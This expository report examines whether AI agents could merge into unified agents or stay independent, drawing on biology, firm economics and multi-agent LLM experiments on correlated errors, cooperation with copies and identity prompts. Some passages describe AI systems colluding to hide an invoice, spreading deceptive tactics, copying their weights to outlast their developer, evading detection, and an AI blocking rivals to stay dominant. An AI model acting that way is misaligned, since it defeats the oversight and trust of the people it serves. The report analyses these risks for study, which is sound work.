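AI systems would stay independent for longer in other star systems than on Earth. Signals cross the solar system in hours, so distance gives a settlement there little protection from a powerful centre. Millidge thinks interstellar distances would give more protection, because defenders would have a long time to prepare and attackers would struggle to dislodge them. An AI system that wanted to stay dominant would therefore try to stop its rivals from launching probes. To secure distant galaxies for itself, it might have to keep stopping them for thousands or even millions of years while its own probes became established.

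Its own settlements could be just as hard to control. A settlement that hears from the centre only once in a million years has to make its own decisions, and its goals may drift as it learns. Because the universe is expanding, some regions will eventually be unable to exchange signals. An agent in one such region could not direct or rewrite an agent in another, so they would fully meet this condition for independence. A centre could prevent drift only by giving its settlements goals so stable that they never needed correction. Those settlements would meet every condition for independent agents except having their own goals.

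## Evidence from biology and human organisations

Independent organisms have joined to form unified ones several times in the history of life. Biologists call these events major transitions in individuality. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives three standard examples. One single-celled organism engulfed another, and together they became the complex type of cell that makes up plants and animals. Later, some of these cells formed multicellular bodies. Later still, some insects formed colonies in which most members help a queen breed instead of breeding themselves.

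Human organisations are less unified than organisms, because employees keep their own goals and can resign. Both show mechanisms that can hold separate parts together, though some of these mechanisms depend on features that AI systems lack.

### How organisms became parts of larger ones

A skin cell or a worker ant gives up offspring of its own and helps others to reproduce. Natural selection can favour this when the others are relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Relatedness, r, measures how likely. It is 1 between members of a clone, 0.5 between a parent and its offspring, and on average 0.5 between full siblings. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a tendency to help raise siblings spreads if

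b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings that survive because of the help, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Suppose an insect gives up four offspring. If its parents mate for life, it is as closely related to its siblings as to its own young, so natural selection favours helping if it raises at least five extra siblings. If its mother takes a new mate, the new young are half-siblings with an r of 0.25, and it must raise at least nine.

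Cooperation is easier for the cells of an animal that grows from one fertilised egg. The cells are clones of one another, so anything that increases the body's reproduction benefits the genes of every cell equally. Howe, Rink and colleagues explain in *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) that starting each generation from a single cell also limits the damage from mutations. A mutation in one of the parent's egg cells will be in every cell of the offspring. If it makes cells uncooperative, the whole offspring does badly, and natural selection removes the mutation.

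In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a little genetic variation is enough to cause conflict between cells. The cells live separately and gather into one body when they need to disperse. Some become spores, while others form a stalk and die. Cells that gather in the wild have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet some lineages cheat by producing more than their share of spores. The species has never become permanently multicellular. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that start out genetically identical and grow by cell division. However, laboratory strains of one flatworm have reproduced for decades only by splitting in two, with no single-cell stage, and seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually.

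Parts also stay together because they do different jobs. In *Volvox* and related algae, a cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. In the simpler species, every cell switches between the two tasks, which limits the size of the colony. *Volvox* has some cells that swim and others that reproduce, so it can do both at once and grow larger.

Once parts have specialised, they may lose the ability to reproduce by themselves. Many animals set aside their reproductive cells early in development, and after that the other cells can pass on their genes only by helping the reproductive ones. Losing independent reproduction can also bind unrelated parts together. The ancestor of mitochondria was unrelated to the cell that engulfed it, but it came to live entirely inside that host and to reproduce only along with it. Offspring usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents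 two lineages from competing inside the same cell.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict these transitions had to overcome. Jacobus Boomsma argues that there was none to resolve at the start, because a worker whose parents mate for life is equally related to siblings and offspring. Bourke accepts this for bodies but not for colonies. If a worker replaces the queen, the colony raises her offspring instead of her siblings, and she is equally related to both. But her sisters then raise nieces and nephews, who are less closely related to them than siblings are. The cells of a body are clones, so each is as closely related to the other cells' descendants as to its own, and it makes no genetic difference which one reproduces.

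Bourke thinks settling such conflicts made colonies more productive and therefore larger. In a larger colony, each worker has less chance of becoming queen, so she loses less by giving up the ability to mate. That would have reduced conflict further and left more room for specialisation.

### Policing in bees and wasps

Workers that cannot mate can often still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness (r) is 0.5 to her own son but only 0.25 to a son of the queen, so laying eggs would seem to benefit her genes. Yet in many species few workers do. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) examined whether this is because the queen or other workers destroy workers' eggs, which is known as policing.

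The study compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the only ten species for which the necessary data existed. Dissections gave the percentage of workers with active ovaries in each species. The study measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely workers' eggs were to survive than the queen's. In one set of honeybee trials, 0.67% of worker-laid eggs (9 of 1,340) survived for 24 hours, compared with 45% of queen-laid eggs (661 of 1,461). A worker's egg was therefore only 1.5% as likely to survive, which makes policing 98.5% effective. The table gives the averages for five of the ten species.

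| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, with a queen | Workers with active ovaries, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

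Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. The result held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks controlled for the species' shared ancestry. More workers were fertile in species whose workers were closely related, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of Hamilton's rule suggests.

Policing can also explain this. A worker is half as related to a sister's son as she is to that sister. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is only 0.30. Her relatedness to their sons is therefore 0.15, less than her relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons, so destroying her sisters' eggs in favour of the queen's helps spread her genes. In the paper wasp, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is about 0.375, so destroying their eggs in favour of the queen's would hinder the spread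 of her genes.

The hornet doesn't fit this explanation. A hornet worker has an r of about 0.34 to her sisters' sons, but workers still destroy nearly all of one another's eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts the relatedness explanation with a second one, that workers destroy the eggs because egg-laying by workers harms the colony. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a research summary, concludes that workers police to make the colony more efficient and not purely because of kinship.

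Among colonies without a queen, which have no policing, fewer workers had active ovaries where relatedness was higher, so kinship does seem to encourage restraint without enforcement. In honeybees, the share of workers with active ovaries rose from 0.07% to 36.4% when colonies lost their queen, while in the Saxon wasp it hardly changed. The honeybee increase can't be attributed to the loss of policing alone, because a colony that loses its queen also loses the young that the workers would otherwise raise.

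The main finding is a correlation across ten species, and the study did not vary policing experimentally. The finding also concerns how modern colonies stay united, whereas Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve in the first place.

Policing doesn't remove every conflict. For example, when female larvae develop into queens, the colony has fewer workers. Some biologists therefore regard a colony as a single organism only in activities that involve little conflict, such as foraging, and not in how it divides food between male and female young. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* shows mathematically that conflict is hard to confine to particular activities. Unless evolution can change two traits separately, conflict over one can make the other worse, even if every member would benefit from the same version of that second trait.

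### Cancer and the limits of unity

Cells that start out genetically identical can still come into conflict. When a mutation arises in one cell, no other cell has it, so relatedness at that gene is zero even if the rest of the genome is identical. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster can then spread through the body, although it may eventually kill the body and the mutant cells with it. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five ways cancer cells break the rules of a body: they divide when they should stop, survive when they should die, stop doing their jobs, take more than their share of resources and damage their surroundings.

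Some of this competition happens in healthy people. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) describes how clones with mutations in known cancer genes spread through normal skin and the lining of the oesophagus as people age. *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality*, a study of four people, found that such clones made up 18 to 32% of the cells in sun-exposed skin. If a tumour develops, it may appear decades after the first mutation. A body can therefore work as a unit while a large share of its cells compete with their neighbours.

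Howe and colleagues distinguish cancer from the cheating found in insect colonies. A worker's son can pass her genes on, but a tumour normally dies with its host. Its cells therefore have only their host's lifetime in which to adapt, whereas the body's defences have evolved over many generations. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams escape this limit because they can spread from one animal to another, and they have adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences.

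### Why firms stop growing

People coordinate through both firms and markets. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if anyone who needs a task done can pay an outsider to do it. He answered that using a market also has costs. The buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract for each exchange. An employer makes one general agreement with an employee and can then give instructions as needs arise. But managing work inside a firm has costs too, and these rise as the firm grows and its managers make more mistakes. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it.

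Suppose buying a task costs 10 in search and bargaining, and organising the nth task inside the firm costs 4 + 0.02n. The two costs are equal at 300 tasks, so the firm stops growing there. The table shows what happens if better communication lowers these costs.

| Change | Cost of buying a task | Cost of organising the nth task inside | Size at which the firm stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 + 0.02n | 300 tasks |
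| Inside costs halve | 10 | 2 + 0.01n | 800 tasks |
| Both costs halve | 5 | 2 + 0.01n | 300 tasks |
| Inside costs halve, and buying becomes cheaper still | 4 | 2 + 0.01n | 200 tasks |

Coase recognised that an invention such as the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it reduced the cost of organising work within a firm more than the cost of buying and selling on the market. Faster communication between AI agents could similarly favour either a unified agent or many independent ones.

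### Communication and hierarchy

Slow communication also affects how a firm is organised. If each of 1,000 employees writes a 300-word report every week, the head of the firm has 300,000 words to read, which would take 83 hours at one word per second. Firms deal with this by adding layers of managers. If each manager oversees ten people, the firm needs 100 supervisors, 10 middle managers and one head. If each supervisor and middle manager condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the head reads only 3,000 words, but a problem that one employee noticed can be left out at either stage of summarising.

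Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could remove much of the need for these layers. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, and so gather information and plan centrally in a way that human executives cannot. At 1,000 words per second, the 300,000 words would take five minutes. The case is strongest if the employees are copies of one agent with the same aims, because the executive would not have to wonder whether their reports were self-serving.

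Besides reading every report, the executive has to notice when two employees' plans conflict. A thousand plans form 499,500 pairs that could conflict, and a million form about 500 billion. Departments reduce this work because most plans in one department have little effect on those in another. A firm of AI agents might therefore keep departments even if it no longer needed layers of managers to carry messages.

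Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that groups of AI agents also face what he calls contextual transaction cost, which arises when one agent's context has to be made usable by another. For example, a solver needs to know why a planner divided a task as it did, and a reviewer needs the evidence behind the solver's answer. Each handoff takes time and processing, may lose or distort details, and creates more to check. Experienced colleagues can often fill such gaps from shared history and informal conversation, but agents with separate contexts have only what the system passes to them.

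Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation and scored each on quality and success relative to cost. Groups with a shared memory and groups that changed their structure to suit the task both did better than a single agent. A market performed about as well as a single agent. An assembly line, a hierarchy and a committee did worse, with the committee last. These rankings depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, which set in advance how features such as ambiguity make context harder to pass on.

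He also ran real models on software repair, legal review and questions about documents and research papers. The table gives the results for small commercial models, with 12 runs for each form.

| Form | Average quality | Success | Efficiency after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 100% | 81.4 |
| Assembly line | 89.0 | 83% | 39.9 |
| Shared memory | 94.1 | 100% | 45.1 |
| Structure chosen to suit the task | 92.6 | 100% | 53.6 |

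The single agent was the most efficient by a wide margin, but it succeeded on every run, so there was little for a group to improve. With weaker open-source models, the single agent succeeded in four of eight runs and each kind of group in five of eight. The samples are too small to establish which form is best, but they do show that passing context between agents can make a group much less efficient, even when all the agents run on the same model and have no reason to mislead each other.

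### Which lessons carry over to AI

Two AI instances with the same weights lack the reason to cooperate that two genetically identical cells have. Hamilton's rule explains which genes spread as organisms reproduce, and identical genes give two cells the same evolutionary interests. AI models get their dispositions from training, and instances with identical weights can have opposing goals, as in the game with the red, blue and green players.

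Selection could still act on AI agents if someone copies some of them more than others. Suppose the company in the earlier example gives all its negotiators the notes of the one that closed the most deals that month. Notes on winning deals with promises the factory can't keep would spread, even though they harm the company. This conflict has the same form as that between a tumour and a body, and it requires only variation and unequal copying, not parents or genes. If the company instead compared whole branches and copied the notes of the most profitable one, notes that helped colleagues would be more likely to spread.

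Restarting agents from a saved state, as a clan would, serves much the same purpose as an animal's single-cell stage, but a company could do it every day and with exact copies. Restarting cannot correct a flaw in the saved state itself. Among animals, lineages without a harmful mutation replace those that have it, but a population of AI agents that all came from one model would have no lineage without the flaw.

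Evidence from hornets suggests that policing doesn't require kinship, but the police must still be able to recognise an offence. Wasps can look for a physical object, an egg, whereas an AI agent working against its group might leave only messages and payments that look ordinary. However, a developer who catches such an agent can rewrite it, while wasps can only attack a nestmate or destroy her eggs.

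The threat of policing also affects AI agents differently from insects. Worker insects became less likely to lay eggs over many generations in which laying rarely succeeded. An agent with frozen weights will hold back only if it already tends to avoid penalties and has some sign that one is likely. Otherwise its developers have to retrain it, and if they train only against the offences they detect, they may favour agents whose offences they miss. Transmissible cancers adapted to their hosts' defences in a similar way.

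Most body cells depend on the body because they die outside it, whereas software can run on any suitable computer. An agent that copied its weights to outside machines could outlast the company that made it, so it would resemble a transmissible cancer more than an ordinary tumour. A group of AI agents can keep its members from leaving only by deliberately maintaining control over access to their weights, money and computing power.

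Coase's argument applies to AI agents with little change, since it requires only that buying from outside and organising work internally both have costs. The size of human firms is a much poorer guide to the possible size of a company of agents. Agents that shared goals and could read one another's files would avoid most of the conflict and slow communication that make people expensive to manage, so their company could grow far larger before outside suppliers became cheaper. Independent agents with private goals would still have to bargain with and check on one another, however fast they communicated.

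## Experiments on groups of AI systems

Experiments need to test separately whether AI systems behave similarly and whether they coordinate. A company's AI accountant and AI auditor might both misread the same invoice because their models share a flaw, even if neither knows the other exists. To coordinate, they would have to adjust their choices to each other, for example by agreeing to hide the invoice. If models from different developers tend to fail in the same way, a world of separately owned systems has fewer independent checks than the number of owners would imply. If instances of one model coordinate without being designed to, they may already be some way towards a unified agent.

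### How alike different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a short description of an iPhone case, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. Their main results cover 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the embeddings to score how similar pairs of answers were. A score near 1 means two answers are very close in meaning.

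When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two different models answering the same request were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison with unrelated requests makes the models look more alike than they are, because even two people answering the same request would stay on topic and write in the same language. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Among answers from 43 of the original models, such pairs typically scored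 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore not evidence that their answers express the same ideas.

Some excess similarity remains. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had similarity scores above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

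Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues began a small comparison with people recruited online, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Users can reduce some of this sameness by changing how they word a request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the answer most models would give, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

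### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models should agree on a question with a right answer, so their mistakes are better evidence of how similar they are than their overall agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, such pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 71 models on a second set of 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

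Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, but higher accuracy was linked to a larger increase in agreement. On the second set, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company than for other pairs, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. A customer who buys leading models from two rival companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

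Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may increasingly be those with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Agreement on errors would then rise with accuracy even if the models' reasoning had become no more similar.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions are sampled. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a test correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. Now suppose that 80% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model independently has an even chance on the rest. Each still scores 90%,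 but their results now match on 90% of the questions. That is 8 percentage points more agreement than expected under a baseline that ignores difficulty, but no more than expected under one that accounts for it.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A test of whether two models have a common flaw should allow for how hard the questions are. If one model is being relied on to catch the other's mistakes, the baseline should not allow for difficulty, because a mistake that both make goes unnoticed even if they made it only because the question was hard.

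Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect a job market. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed its top quarter. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Part of the difference is reasonable, since every firm should reject applicants who are unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would still have faced a market much like a single employer, even though the firms never communicated.

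### What a second opinion is worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of asking several models. If n models are about equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, an average of their answers is as reliable as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than two.

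*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.91 when one model answered repeatedly and 0.59 between different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Averaging across all 15 models did not reduce the overall bias, although it would have made it nearly four times smaller if the models' biases had been independent. Removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged barely changed the shared error, so faulty answer keys were not its main cause.

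Larger models also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. A weaker but different judge can therefore add more independent evidence than a second leading one, though it also makes more mistakes. The experiment does not show why leading models tend to make mistakes together.

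*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The table shows what each of these correlations would mean for a larger group if every pair in it had that correlation. The last row uses the middle of the human range.

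| Source of the answers | Correlation of errors | Value of ten answers | Value of any number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | At most 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.3 | At most 1.3 |
| Different small models | 0.59 | 1.6 | At most 1.7 |
| Leading models from different companies, as judges | 0.42 | 2.1 | At most 2.4 |
| Human forecasters | 0.2 | 3.6 | At most 5 |

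The forecasting figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors after every toss, because neither could have known the result. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human range comes from other questions, some of which may have been more predictable.

Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 15 leading models a mixed test of 480 questions, and all of them failed on 3.3% of the questions. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 0.11%. On a harder test of 200 questions, the figures were 3.0% and 0.5%. The gap remained with only one model from each company. These rates come from 16 and 6 questions, so a few ambiguous ones could account for much of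 the gap. Even so, a company that uses many models to check safety certificates should not assume that at least one of them will notice any given fault.

Not every study finds strong correlations between leading models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses to 62 tasks deviated from what they should have been. Most models deviated in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90. But the two that deviated least, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. With 62 tasks, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which is still low. This conflicts with the finding that better models share more mistakes, and suggests that the pattern depends on the task and on how researchers score it.

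Even if the correlation between models' errors rises with ability, more capable models could still fail together less often. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will be wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their successors are each wrong on only 5% but have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on 3.1%. But when one of the older models is wrong, the other is right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for the newer ones. A second model would then be less useful as a check, even though the pair had become more reliable.

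### Whether similar models cooperate

The models did not need to interact in any of these studies. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, can be used to examine whether they take each other into account. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both cheat than if they both cooperate.

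A player who expects the other to reason in the same way might still cooperate. If s is the probability that both will make the same choice, cooperating earns 3s on average and cheating earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above about 71%. Kulveit thought this kind of evidential reasoning might let instances coordinate without exchanging messages.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in this game and gave each one a score for how similar the other player was. The effect of the score varied widely between models. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly to full cooperation once it was high enough, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually. GPT-4o chose almost at random at every level and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, the models' behaviour generally shifted as a formal model of the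 game predicted, and it matched the predictions more closely when the models reasoned more. More capable models might therefore cooperate more reliably with their copies, as long as they still treat similarity as a reason to cooperate.

Despite the study's title, this cooperation need not mean that models care about their own kind, because two purely selfish players could make the same calculation.

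The experimenters also supplied the similarity score. Outside the experiment, an instance would have to work out whether it was dealing with a copy, and another agent could lie about being one. The results show that some models will act on a claim of similarity, but not that instances of the same model normally recognise and help each other. A sentence in their instructions might determine whether the company's buyer and a supplier's negotiator compete or collude.

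### When a group does more than its members

Some tasks require agents to behave differently from one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a guessing game in which each agent picks a number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

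Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 500, and each guesses 60, for a total of 600. If they all respond by guessing 40, the total falls to 400, and it can keep alternating between 600 and 400. They would succeed if five moved to 40 and five stayed at 60, but nobody tells them who should move. Having the same weights is a handicap here because instances that react the same way overshoot together.

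Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, the agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

One of his tests asks whether the group's total error now predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do:

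S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + I(X₂,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + …]

V is the group's error, and X₁ and X₂ are the guesses of individual agents relative to an equal share of the target. I is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, as in Krakauer and colleagues' measure of individuality. A positive S means that the group's state contains predictive information beyond what its members contain separately. S can be negative even for a well-coordinated group, because the subtraction counts information that several agents share several times.

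When pooled, the groups in all three conditions showed signs of such joint information, though only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold of significance. The plain groups also show that joint structure is not the same as useful coordination, because agents that repeatedly overshoot together produce a pattern too. In another test, the combined guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only in the third condition, where agents also settled into the most distinct roles.

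Riedl concludes that the right instructions can turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Neither joint information nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. The estimated improvement in performance from the third condition's increase in joint information fell just short of statistical significance.

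The game measures coordination towards a goal the experimenter gave every agent, so it can't show whether the agents would form common goals of their own. It also doesn't meet the causal test of collective agency, which requires a model that treats the group as one agent to keep predicting the group's behaviour after its circumstances change. All the conclusions come from one simple game, and the main measures cover only two or three agents at a time, so they could miss patterns that involve the whole group.

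Larger groups succeeded at the game less often. In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 would be about 37% of those for a group of 3.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. Greater ability therefore seems to help among weaker models. It also created a new problem for Qwen3 agents, which sometimes reasoned endlessly about what the feedback implied about the other agents. More capable systems might avoid such loops, or might model each other so deeply that the loops get worse.

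### Which structure works best

Developers usually have a choice between one agent and a group with explicit roles and messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step joins their results without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
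- **Decentralised:** every agent discusses the task with every other.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents can also discuss it among themselves.

"Independent" here means only that the agents can't communicate with each other. They all work on the same task, and none has its own goals or resources. The comparison therefore covers different ways of sharing information and control, but not whether agents with separate interests do better than agents with common ones.

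The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task. Every structure had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds, so each agent in a group had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The table shows how three of the structures compared with a single agent on four types of task.

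| Task | Success of a single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 57% better | 81% better | 75% better |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 35% worse | About the same | 9% better |
| Office work | 62.9% | 11% worse | 1% worse | 6% better |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 70% worse | 50% worse | 42% worse |

Financial analysis suits a group because agents can work on different parts of it at the same time. One agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. A single agent had to do its searches one after another and covered less material.

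The *Minecraft* tasks required agents to make objects in steps, each depending on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to the recipe and a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Hybrid groups did best of the four kinds of group, but still did 39% worse than a single agent.

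On software repair, every kind of group did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. On computer administration tasks, independent groups did 2% better and centralised groups 19% worse. Each combination in these two sets covered only 20 tasks, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that groups tended not to help once a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time. The decentralised groups' gain on office work is an exception. The statistical model behind this rule explained only 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing. It is therefore more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting how well that structure will perform.

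The study also reports that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. Groups failed on about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, which is a more direct measure of errors. The independent groups had no way to vote, and a simple majority rule might have removed some of their errors. Even with equal limits on reasoning, coordination added overhead of 58% for independent groups, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids, by the study's measure.

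Token use also limits how large a group should be. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that worked together to build applications. Total token use rose with group size, but use per agent fell until the group reached about eight agents, then rose. The best size would probably differ for work that is easier to divide than software development.

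These results support Liu's argument about the overhead of passing context between agents. A unified agent with many parts could avoid some of that overhead if its parts worked in parallel but read from and wrote to the same memory. None of the four kinds of group in the experiments used that arrangement.

The 45% threshold isn't necessarily a fixed limit for future systems. A more capable model will pass it on more of today's tasks, which would reduce the benefit of using groups for those tasks, but people will also give such a model harder work. The effect of task structure will probably last longer. Extra agents can help with a company's financial analysis because several can search at once, but they can't speed up work in which each step has to wait for the one before.

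### Telling a model what it is

A developer can also try to change how instances treat each other by telling them what they are. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper, reports experiments in which models were told to identify with, for example, one instance, a set of weights or a model family. In one test, a model with an assigned identity rated how willing it would be to switch to others.

*incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends that test to identities that contradict themselves. Such an identity might state that the model is only the present conversation and also that it will outlive the conversation. The post reports that some models still preferred an incoherent identity when they could have switched to a coherent one. This is perhaps unsurprising for older models, which often miss the contradiction, but a weaker form of this preference also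 appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

This makes stable preferences harder to interpret. A model told to identify with its weights might say it wants to keep that identity because it found the description convincing. But if it also defends an impossible identity, it may simply be following its instructions. A model could also state this preference without treating its copies any differently.

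The experiments on cooperation and guessing provide more direct evidence that descriptions can change behaviour. Some models cooperated more when the instructions described the other player as similar to them, and agents with personas took on more distinct roles even though they all had the same weights. Neither experiment varied whether a model thought of itself as an instance, a set of weights or a family. To test that, a researcher could tell half of the company's instances that each is a single conversation and the other half that they are all one set of weights. Each instance could then either finish its own task or give up its computing time so that a copy could finish a more valuable one. If the second half gave up their time more often, the description would have made them act in a more unified way.

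Such an effect would let a developer make a population of agents more unified or less so by editing a paragraph, without retraining. An intruder who could edit that paragraph could do the same. The weaker results in newer models suggest that the method could become less reliable as models get better at detecting descriptions of themselves that can't be true.

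## Observations of deployed groups of AI agents

Records of AI agents doing real work in groups can show behaviour that no experimenter thought to test for. But the people who run a group usually choose most of its structure. If sub-agents follow an orchestrator because a developer told them to, this does not show that agents would form a hierarchy without such instructions.

### Groups that people set up

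A typical group has an orchestrator and several specialists, which in Liu's account include planners, solvers, reviewers and memory managers. No single agent has all the group's information. The planner has the list of subtasks, the solver has a draft and the reviewer has its objections, and they share information through files and logs. Once an agent saves a statement in those files, the others may treat it as established. People remain responsible for the result. If a law firm uses agents to review contracts, its lawyers are still accountable for the advice.

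Individual users set up groups of agents too. Anthropic sorts sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, into nine kinds of work, one of which is orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a frank account of directing a large group of agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. It gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents.

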